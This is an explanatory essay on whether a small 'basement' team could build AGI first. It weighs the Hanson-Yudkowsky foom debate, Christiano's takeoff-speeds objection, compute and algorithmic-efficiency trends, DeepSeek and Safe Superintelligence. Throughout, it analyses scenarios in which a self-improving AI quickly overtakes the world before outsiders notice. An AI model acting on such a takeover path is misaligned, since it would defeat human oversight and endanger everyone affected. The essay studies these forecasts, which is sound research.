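# Could a small team build AGI first? The frontier-scale objection to "basement" takeoff scenarios

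## The basement scenario and the 2021 objection to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect it have long disagreed about who will build it first and how much warning everyone else will get. In the basement scenario, a small group finds the right algorithm and secretly builds an AGI on modest hardware. The system then improves itself so fast that it overtakes the world before outsiders notice. The frontier-scale objection is that the first AGI will come from large, well-funded projects with close rivals, so a small team is unlikely to get far ahead unnoticed. The frontier here means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the organisations that build them.

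The dispute is part of a wider one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming impact. Takeoff is called fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. Whether a small team could build AGI first matters for safety because regulators and rivals can watch a few large companies far more easily than an unknown number of small teams.

### Origins in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

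In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly. They debated the question again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. MIRI later collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

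"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI becoming much more capable by improving itself, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. That AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Hanson also expected an economy full of machine intelligences to grow very quickly, but he thought many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single system could get far ahead of all the others.

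According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" came up often at Jane Street as shorthand for Yudkowsky's side of the argument. The basement was fairly literal at the time. In 2006 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was openly seeking money to build a self-improving AI of its own. Yudkowsky's rough estimate was that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. He expected good algorithms to matter much more than compute, meaning the calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it.

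Hanson had already made much of the later objection in 2008. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone that computers could help people make better computer tools faster, and he led a skilled group that worked on this. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record it, was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come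 from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Unequal resources widen it, and so does "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Shared standards and information leaks narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He thought recursivity was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

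### "Takeoff Speeds" and the 2021 chat logs

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), made the best-known case against a sudden takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". The essay's main prediction is that gross world product, the world's total yearly economic output, will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the current rate, which Christiano later put at 3 to 4 per cent, doubling takes around twenty years. His "slow" takeoff would therefore still be the fastest economic change in history, and he stressed that it meant AI would transform the world sooner, well before anyone had a superintelligence.

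Three years later MIRI hosted a series of chatroom conversations on the future of AI and published the logs with little editing. MIRI (2021) summarises Christiano's view as being that something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably take people by surprise and lead very quickly to world-changing abilities. On 14 September Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay and then debated it. They continued on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, who often worked out where the other two disagreed. When the three resumed later that week, Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, argued largely on Christiano's side.

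Yudkowsky dismissed the economic test. He expected world output to stay near its usual trend until the world abruptly ended, because regulation and inertia would keep weaker AI systems from changing much of the economy. The frontier-scale objection does not depend on the test, since someone could doubt that world output will ever double in four years and still think that the first AGI will come from a giant project with rivals close behind.

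### Four separate claims

The basement picture runs together four claims, and each of them could be true without the other three.

- The team is small. By Yudkowsky's count about 15 people built AlphaGo, the Go program from the laboratory DeepMind, but they had Google's chips behind them, published their methods and set off no takeoff.
- The compute is small. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked the others to suppose that some undiscovered algorithm could reason about science as well as a person without a great deal of compute. A laboratory with thousands of staff might be the one to find it, announce it the same week and need years to make it useful.
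- The work is secret. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the public, and as Christiano pointed out it took years and tens of billions of dollars.
- The takeoff is fast. In the debate volume Yudkowsky himself declined to rule out a foom that begins inside a large agency with huge amounts of hardware from the start.

Refuting one claim therefore does not refute the others. Evidence that AGI needs an enormous data centre would rule out the basement scenario, but it would be weak evidence about how quickly the system in the data centre might improve.

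### The objection, premise by premise

Christiano and Shulman never set their argument out formally. Put together from the logs, it runs roughly as follows.

1. In a crowded field, a group whose effort is small next to past work on the problem rarely gains a large multiple over the best existing system.
2. AI will be such a field before anyone reaches AGI, with spending that a small team cannot match.
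3. So the first AGI will have slightly weaker predecessors and close rivals.
4. So the surprise will be limited.

Christiano agreed that a group can make giant improvements when it is big relative to earlier efforts in an area. He read AlphaGo this way, as a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard. But he was sceptical of what he called an innovation, a gain that takes little work to find compared with the work that has already gone into the problem. In a further exchange with Yudkowsky on 23 September, he said that the more people have searched an area, the more it takes to do much better, and that this looks like an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning or semiconductors. He said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a single clever idea did as much good as four times the compute.

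Bensinger questioned whether such regularities bear on AGI at all. Whether general intelligence can be achieved by an algorithm that needs little compute is a question of computer science, and it is hard to see how the history of ships and bridges could settle it. Shulman answered that the history is evidence about how ideas are distributed. In the technologies explored so far, including computer science, progress has mostly been the sum of many contributions, few of them large enough to dominate. A record-breaking algorithmic leap just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be, in his words, a "separate, additional miracle". This seems a fair reason to give the leap a low probability, but it can't show that the algorithm does not exist. Yudkowsky thought that the emergence of human intelligence, though a single case, was better evidence about minds than any number of examples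 from bridge-building.

In 2021, the claim that AI would become a crowded field was still a forecast. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest so heavily that a newcomer would face an industry with trillions of dollars of cumulative research behind it. He said a jump in which the industry spent ten times its entire past research budget within a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky answered that AI research at the time looked nothing like the crowded industry Christiano predicted. He could imagine that changing, but asked how anyone could be confident in advance that it would.

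Christiano's essay argues that if the field does fill up, the pursuit of profit will produce weaker predecessors to an AGI capable of taking over the world. If a company can raise some sum to train such an AGI, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half that sum for a system that could merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to foom, arguing that an AI that can foom in a day comes years after one that could have done it in a month, so the slower one would have gone first. Yudkowsky called the inference from similar technology to similar impact invalid. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 new ones but grows without limit at 1.001, so almost all of the technology can be in place with almost none of the effect. Christiano's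 argument therefore depends on usefulness rising fairly smoothly as systems improve, which crowding makes more likely but does not guarantee.

The conclusion about surprise is the weakest step in the argument. It assumes that outsiders can see the predecessors, but a company can keep a prototype secret. It also concerns only the size of the lead and the amount of warning, not the speed of progress. Christiano and Shulman both expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI did most of the research. In one of Christiano's illustrations, AI output doubles every year under human researchers, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after AI took over would fit within a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months). Such a takeoff could feel very sudden to most people, even if several companies remained equally advanced throughout.

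### What Christiano and Yudkowsky did not claim

Christiano's case rests at least as much on accumulated research effort as on compute. When he told Yudkowsky that nobody would be able to repeat a success like AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go and chess, he named the industry's cumulative research and development as the obstacle. He had in mind a level of investment at which skilled labour would be the main bottleneck, and said that frontier projects have already made the easy improvements. Compute enters his argument as a large part of the spending and as his measure of an improvement's size. But a small team that got a giant data centre would still lack thousands of accumulated refinements, much as Hanson had said of Engelbart. Cheaper chips would not by themselves make the basement scenario work, because the established laboratories could buy them too.

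Yudkowsky was no longer insisting on the basement scenario. In a separate chat in early September 2021, Yudkowsky (2021) said that in anything like the current world DeepMind would get AGI first, with other groups perhaps months to two years behind. He also said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity AI systems needed before they began to generalise, and by how fast they improved with more compute. He saw this as supporting his side against Hanson, since it made rapid gains possible even before any foom. But it fits badly with the desktop computer of 2008, because if ability comes from adding compute, whoever has the most compute starts with an advantage. When Christiano predicted that AGI would be a "gigantic megaproject", Yudkowsky replied that this would not shock him, although he would begin to be surprised if the investment exceeded the cost of a leading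 chip factory.

He kept the older picture's idea that the decisive work might happen outside the areas that received most of the money. His example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, a strange prototype built while the world was spending heavily on other ways to travel. He told Christiano that a trillion dollars could flow into AI research and the system that mattered might still come from a neglected part of it. He therefore judged whether a field was really crowded by whether somebody could spend a billion dollars on the specific path that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

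## Large leaps by small teams in crowded fields

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed over whether AGI would be more like an innovation or an industry, and Christiano agreed with that description. An innovation in this sense starts as a prototype that few people are working on. In an industry, many well-funded groups try to improve the same measure of performance, and each improvement is small.

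Christiano thought that successful technologies start in small fields that later become crowded. A prototype attracts little money because it isn't useful yet. As people make it useful, it attracts more money and engineers, the easy improvements run out, and progress settles into many small steps. Large jumps therefore happen mostly early, when they matter little to the wider world. He saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a typical industry that was still far from mature in 2021, when he guessed that work on language models was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. So he expected more jumps in AI, but smaller ones as investment grew.

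### How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend

Christiano tried to measure AlphaGo's jump in playing strength, the jump that Yudkowsky cited most often. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in early 2016 was close to that trend, since it was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012 and about one of those stones came from more hardware.

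The larger break came with AlphaZero. Using figures from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version that played only Go, Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that was sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware, and a little more because self-play tends to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That left seven to nine years, up from his estimate of five or six at the start of the conversation. In a later edit, he settled on about ten.

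Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a scale that made the jump look modest. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

Ten years is a very large jump, but it is weak evidence against the premise because computer Go had been a field of hobbyists and lone programmers, and even the first AlphaGo had far more engineering behind it than any earlier attempt. Chess would have been a fairer test because people had worked on it much harder, but neither man knew how much neural networks had improved the best chess programs.

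### Prototypes at the edge of a big field

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as evidence that the money spent in a broad field is a poor measure of the effort going into the design that matters. Companies were spending billions on better software at the time, yet no comparable team was trying to build a similar system. He made the same point about the Wright Flyer, and about the first atomic pile and bomb compared with all military research. Nor did the predecessors achieve a fraction of the result. The Wrights' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 per cent slower. An almost critical pile did precede the first critical one in Chicago, but only by about an hour.

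He connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something valuable that can be found out but that few people yet know or believe. Thiel thinks innovation has slowed partly because people no longer believe secrets exist. Yudkowsky said Christiano's essay assumes there will be no secrets left about how to build AGI. For that to be true, many powerful organisations would have to know the right path and its value, and already be spending on it as early as they could. He thought this described a better-run planet that would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. On Earth, he thought AGI might well meet his test of someone spending $1 billion on the key path before anyone else spends $100 million.

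Christiano did not dispute that the Flyer's first flight was sudden. He replied that people had to make aeroplanes much better before they were important, and that this was closely connected to why so few had been working on them. Cotra said the first flight was a jump in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, rather than in the cost of travelling a mile, which a whole industry was trying to reduce. She added that, on Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight.

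Christiano found the atomic bomb harder to fit with his view and treated it as the outer limit of what was plausible. Yudkowsky said one could surely draw some graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano answered that the bomb was still much less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of that share. Christiano thought that after a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more, the bomb became a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar.

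The basement scenario requires a small team to build something that has an enormous effect at once. The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb each meet only part of that requirement. A tiny team built the Flyer, but it changed little at first, and the bomb, which had an enormous effect immediately, came from a giant state project.

### Where one draws the boundary of a field

The premise also depends on what counts as one field. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wrights took it up, but flight in general was fairly crowded, since it included balloons and airships. If a small group built AGI with an unfamiliar technique, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that the technique had been a separate, uncrowded field. If fields can be redefined this way to fit any outcome, the premise can't be used to make predictions.

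In a reply to readers of the logs, Christiano defined the field by its goal. He argued that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will be working towards it by many different routes, and he would be surprised to see a neglected technique suddenly overtake all of them. New techniques usually start out worse than the old ones and need work to catch up. In small areas nobody notices them until they overtake, but in big ones investors tend to arrive well before that, as they did with solar power and digital computers. This definition makes the premise testable, but the premise then depends on investors being alert, which Yudkowsky doubted. Christiano was not certain of the premise either. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent by his own economic definition, and at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

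Shulman's "separate, additional miracle" argument is about timing. If, for illustration, leaps of the necessary size came at random about once in fifty years, the chance of one in any given two years would be about 4 per cent. But Shulman thought milestones were more likely than usual to be reached during a favourable jump, and gave the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that three researchers in Toronto trained on two consumer graphics cards in 2012. He also doubted that the human brain was good evidence for a fundamental leap in software, since more hardware and gradually stronger selection for thinking and culture could explain much of it.

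Yudkowsky compared this to counting, at the dawn of humanity, how often earlier adaptations had helped animals in many environments at once. The count would have been low, but humans still emerged. The main question seems to be whether the leap and AGI are independent events. Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. If he was right, the insight and AGI would arrive close together because the insight would lead to AGI, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake.

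### What would count as a leap

The two men made the most progress when they looked for results that Christiano's view ruled out. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano read their paper as showing that it matched earlier translation systems with about 100 times less compute from English to German, and about 10 times less from English to French. The size of the improvement surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. He still thought it was a smaller jump than AlexNet, and that later jumps would keep shrinking towards the factor of four he had named. He said that teams of 10 to 20 people getting 100-fold speed-ups as AGI approached would be very far from the world he expected.

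The research group Epoch AI calls this measure the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose a small team has a hundredth of the leader's compute but knows everything the leader knows. To match the leader, it needs a gain of 100. If each new idea gave a gain of 4, three ideas would multiply to 64 and four to 256, so the team would need four ideas that the leader doesn't have. Two ideas with a gain of 10 each would also be enough.

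That assumes the leader doesn't improve in the meantime. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which cluster around a factor of three. A team that took a year to catch up, without access to the leader's improvements, would therefore need roughly a 300-fold gain. It would also have to keep its ideas secret, because once the leader copied them, the leader would be a hundred times ahead again.

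Compute-equivalent gain can miss the kind of leap that worried Yudkowsky most. He thought trouble was more likely to start when an innovation made a previously impossible step possible with a lot of compute. If the old method can't achieve that step with any amount of compute, there is no finite multiple to compare. In one scenario he sketched, Google Brain publishes what looks like a 20 per cent improvement, and another project then uses it to make an AI that keeps learning as it runs. Holden Karnofsky asked him about groups with budgets of $1 million to $10 million a year far surpassing laboratories with more than $1 billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible in principle but was no longer what he mainly expected, because so many recent results had come from people using huge amounts of compute.

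### EfficientZero

In early November 2021, while he and Christiano were still talking, Yudkowsky raised a possible counterexample: EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. He said that the result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view outright, because DeepMind had put serious effort into what Yudkowsky considered the line of work closest to AGI.

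The ratio of 2,000 was misleading because MuZero had also reached a higher standard of play. The independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the version of MuZero built to reuse old frames would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its performance. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which would make another fourfold gain unremarkable. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so few frames, and just combining its method with MuZero's would have beaten that record comfortably. DeepMind then published similar work that barely mentioned learning Atari from few frames.

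Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and conceded the point to Christiano. But he argued that one case settles little, because most weeks will look smooth even if progress is jerky. He added that if the gain came because nobody had pushed hard on this benchmark for two years, AGI might come from an equally neglected area. Christiano accepted that his view depends on AGI not coming from such an area. He was willing to have his view tested in areas at least as crowded as language modelling was in 2021, where large leaps would count heavily against it.

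### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

Language models have since become that kind of crowded area, by a wide margin, and the forecast that gains would shrink has done worse there than the forecast about who would make them. The largest single advance since 2021 is probably the reasoning model. Developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and it learns to work through a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, would have needed around ten times more training compute to do as well on one test of hard science questions and two of competition mathematics.

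That is well above Christiano's factor of four, and it came three years after he named that figure. It should be discounted somewhat, because step-by-step working helps most in science and mathematics, and because reasoning models use more compute on every answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. Even so, it should have surprised anyone who had expected the gains from single ideas to have become small by 2024.

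But the leap came from one of the field's leaders, OpenAI, which built o1 on top of its existing models, rather than from a small outside team. Competitors were also able to keep up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the rate of improvement at the frontier nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, roughly as reasoning models spread through the leading laboratories. So the idea made the whole frontier move faster, which is closer to what Christiano expected of a big industry than to foom.

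Other improvements look more like his picture. A comparison in the 2023 paper on Mamba, a rival to the transformer, suggests that six years of refinements to the transformer had together cut the compute needed by a factor of about five. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* proposes that the key advances are compute-dependent, meaning that they improve results only in large models, which may explain why important ideas tend to come from big laboratories. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, is an exception, since it already helped the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. If the hypothesis is right for most of the other advances, a team with little compute could test the right idea and see no reason to pursue it.

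In January 2025, many people saw DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, as the small outsider of the basement scenario. Its reasoning model R1 performed nearly as well as o1 and was widely reported to have cost less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and DeepSeek stated in its own report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The company later said that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. However, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion.

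DeepSeek was also following. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and following costs much less than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months, so a four-month wait would cut it to a quarter. DeepSeek did have ideas of its own, and it published how R1 worked, which OpenAI had not done for o1. R1 is good evidence that a leader's advantage wears off quickly, but it doesn't show a cheap project taking the lead.

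### Small laboratories with a great deal of money

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest thing in 2026 to Yudkowsky's picture. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. Sutskever thinks the returns from enlarging current language models are diminishing, and *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that he wants a completely different technical route. The company has disclosed almost none of its research. Sutskever's fullest description of it, quoted in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* (卜), is that it concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works.

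SSI is small. In July 2026, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) counted 33 people on its LinkedIn page and reported that it had no revenue and had already raised $7 billion. That month, Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI after a rare look at its research. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion, which would bring the total raised to more than $350 million for each person listed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI says the deal will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever said SSI made the deal because it now had research worth scaling up and needed a big computer to do it.

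If SSI's idea works and nobody else is funding anything similar, it will have been a secret in Thiel's sense, and Yudkowsky's test of $1 billion against $100 million may already have been met. That would seriously weaken Christiano's premise. It would lend less support to the basement scenario, because SSI, a team of a few dozen that believes it has the right idea, has sought billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the world's largest chipmaker has seen its work.

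The idea has not yet been publicly proven. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first product might be close. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded in 2025, also has Nvidia's backing and released its first model in July 2026. Neither laboratory has so far overtaken the large companies.

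## How much compute and money the first AGI would need

The objection's second premise is that AI will be a crowded field before anyone reaches AGI, with spending that a small team cannot match. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky both named amounts of money that would help show which of them was closer to the truth.

### The spending markers of 2021 and the bills of 2026

Christiano and colleagues discussed spending near the end of their conversation on 21 September. Yudkowsky said that if individual AGI megaprojects passed $50 billion, an outsider should begin to suspect, weakly, that Christiano's view was more accurate than his own. Spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence. Yudkowsky's view did not rule that out, but he thought it was perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view. Someone initially undecided between the two would then give Christiano's about a 95 per cent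 chance of being right. When Christiano and colleagues resumed the discussion later that week, Yudkowsky restated both thresholds as money invested in a single model. He added that he could imagine reading a headline about a $50 billion investment years before the end, because some corporations could simply decide to spend that much.

Christiano imagined Google spending $100 billion to train one model while the industry spent far more. He estimated that the entire effort, including chip manufacturing, data centres and research, would cost around $10 trillion. He gave that number after reading Yudkowsky's, so the two are not independent, though he said it was the sort of figure he often had in mind. He also thought a lower true figure would make a fast takeoff significantly more likely.

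The marker for a single model is the hardest to check, because companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. A laboratory's total compute spending sets an upper limit, since it also covers experiments and customer use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. So if a "megaproject" is a laboratory, as Yudkowsky's first wording allows, OpenAI is reaching his lower marker in one year. If a megaproject is a single model, probably nobody has reached that marker yet. That may change soon, because Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace it would pass a yearly rate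 of $100 billion in the spring of 2027.

Industry totals are much larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Christiano's $10 trillion for the whole effort is the only 2021 figure that can fairly be compared with these totals. The industry would take about ten years to spend that much at the current rate, and most of the chips probably do not serve frontier AI. Christiano also expected AI hardware, software and research to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. A trillion dollars is roughly 1 per cent of gross world product.

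The field has become as crowded as Christiano expected, although spending is still well below the largest sums he named. But these bills only show what companies are willing to spend on current methods, and AGI might cost far less with a better method.

### Brains as evidence for cheap intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks so because brains exist. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind needs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030. Yudkowsky found the figure entirely plausible for anyone with algorithms as sophisticated as the brain's. Gaming chips already exceed it but have not produced AGI by themselves, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint that Moravec was right about the hardware trend but left out the algorithms.

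Yudkowsky and Christiano also guessed how much sooner AGI would arrive if hardware doubled. Yudkowsky guessed about three months, and he expected software to matter even more as AGI approached. Christiano guessed about a year. A company with 100 times a small team's compute is about 6.6 doublings ahead, which is a lead of about 20 months by Yudkowsky's guess and more than six years by Christiano's.

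Much of their disagreement came from how they interpreted human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence depended mostly on brain size, larger animals should have reached human-level intelligence first. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and a large dinosaur could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of its energy. He concluded that hominids had better neural algorithms, which made each additional synapse more useful.

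Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mainly brain size or neuron count. He said elephants mostly need big brains to operate big bodies, and he believed they have far fewer synapses than humans. Brains had also been growing unusually fast among both primates and birds, so whatever made growth worthwhile was probably there before humans split from chimpanzees. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among humans to estimate a gap of about four standard deviations, which would put a chimpanzee level with a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison was fair, since people with such low scores may mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones.

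When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky said his firmest claim was that 95 per cent of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. That brings the two accounts fairly close together, since in both better algorithms came first and rapid growth in size followed. It doesn't settle how much compute AGI needs. On Christiano's reading, the final step was mostly scaling, which favours whoever can afford to scale. But the human brain is only about three times the size of its ancestors', and tripling compute is not a large purchase for a company. Christiano could answer that much of what humans achieved with the larger brain came from culture, which took tens of thousands of years to build up.

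Yudkowsky expected one to four further insights, and thought a GPT-like design would need far more than ten times the compute to match a system built on them, if it could match it at all. Christiano thought that adding layers, and perhaps changing what the model is rewarded for, would be enough.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Even without a new insight, steady improvements in software could eventually bring AGI within a small team's budget. In 2021, Christiano used image recognition as his benchmark. The compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. He predicted that the compute needed for a foom would fall significantly more slowly than twofold a year, and that other tasks would tend to show the same pattern.

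That was too low for frontier language models. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI has since used its capabilities index to estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's catch-up estimate is ten times higher, at about 60-fold. These figures count only training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes the cost of answering, found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and economic forces.

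*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that those rates favor a team with little money. Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern transformer with older equivalents and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the transformer design itself, reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A team that hopes to catch up by combining several ideas should therefore expect less than the product of their separate gains. After adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they found a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale over the whole period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

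They attribute most of the gap between 100 and 22,000 to improvements that become more valuable as compute increases. To test this, they trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they set a harder target. They extrapolate that it would be 352-fold at a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. A better split of compute between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the better split, which both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

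The study extrapolates a long way from its largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards. Its multipliers could also be sensitive to exactly how LSTMs scale. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

The result partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. In 2021 Christiano thought that a well-tuned LSTM lagged only about threefold behind a transformer, and Yudkowsky was sceptical. Yudkowsky seems to have been right, and a single design change accounted for 72 per cent of the measured progress, which looks more like a few big insights than a long series of small ones. But the change helped most for people with a great deal of compute. At small scale, Christiano's forecast of less than twofold a year holds up.

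### Who benefits from a better algorithm

Algorithms that make training cheaper don't necessarily help small teams overtake large ones, because the large ones can use them too. Suppose a new method makes all compute ten times as effective. A team with 1 unit can now do what used to take 10, and a company with 1,000 units can do what used to take 10,000. More groups can reach a given level of ability, but the company still reaches each new level first.

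If the gain grows with scale, the company's lead gets larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with very little compute, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from a decade of Moore's law. For developers at the frontier, the gain was in the thousands. A new method might even do worse than the old one in a small test and better only in a large one.

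But this protects large laboratories only against ideas they already know or can copy quickly. The argument is strong for ordinary progress in language models, where ideas spread fast, but much weaker for the kind of secret Yudkowsky had in mind.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the models ordinary hardware can run are less than a year behind the frontier. The fuller version of the finding, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, is that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

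However, running a model is much easier than creating one. The person with the gaming chip downloads a model that another organisation has trained, often on a large cluster. If the pattern held for AGI, someone in a basement might be running a copy within about a year of the first AGI. That would matter a great deal for controlling the technology, but it wouldn't mean that person had built AGI first.

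### Byrnes's defence of the basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a version of the scenario to which none of these trends directly applies. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doesn't think language models will ever become AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different method, closer to how the brain learns, probably in 5 to 25 years.

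His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across the whole surface. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design that evolved on the African savannah later allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet worked out.

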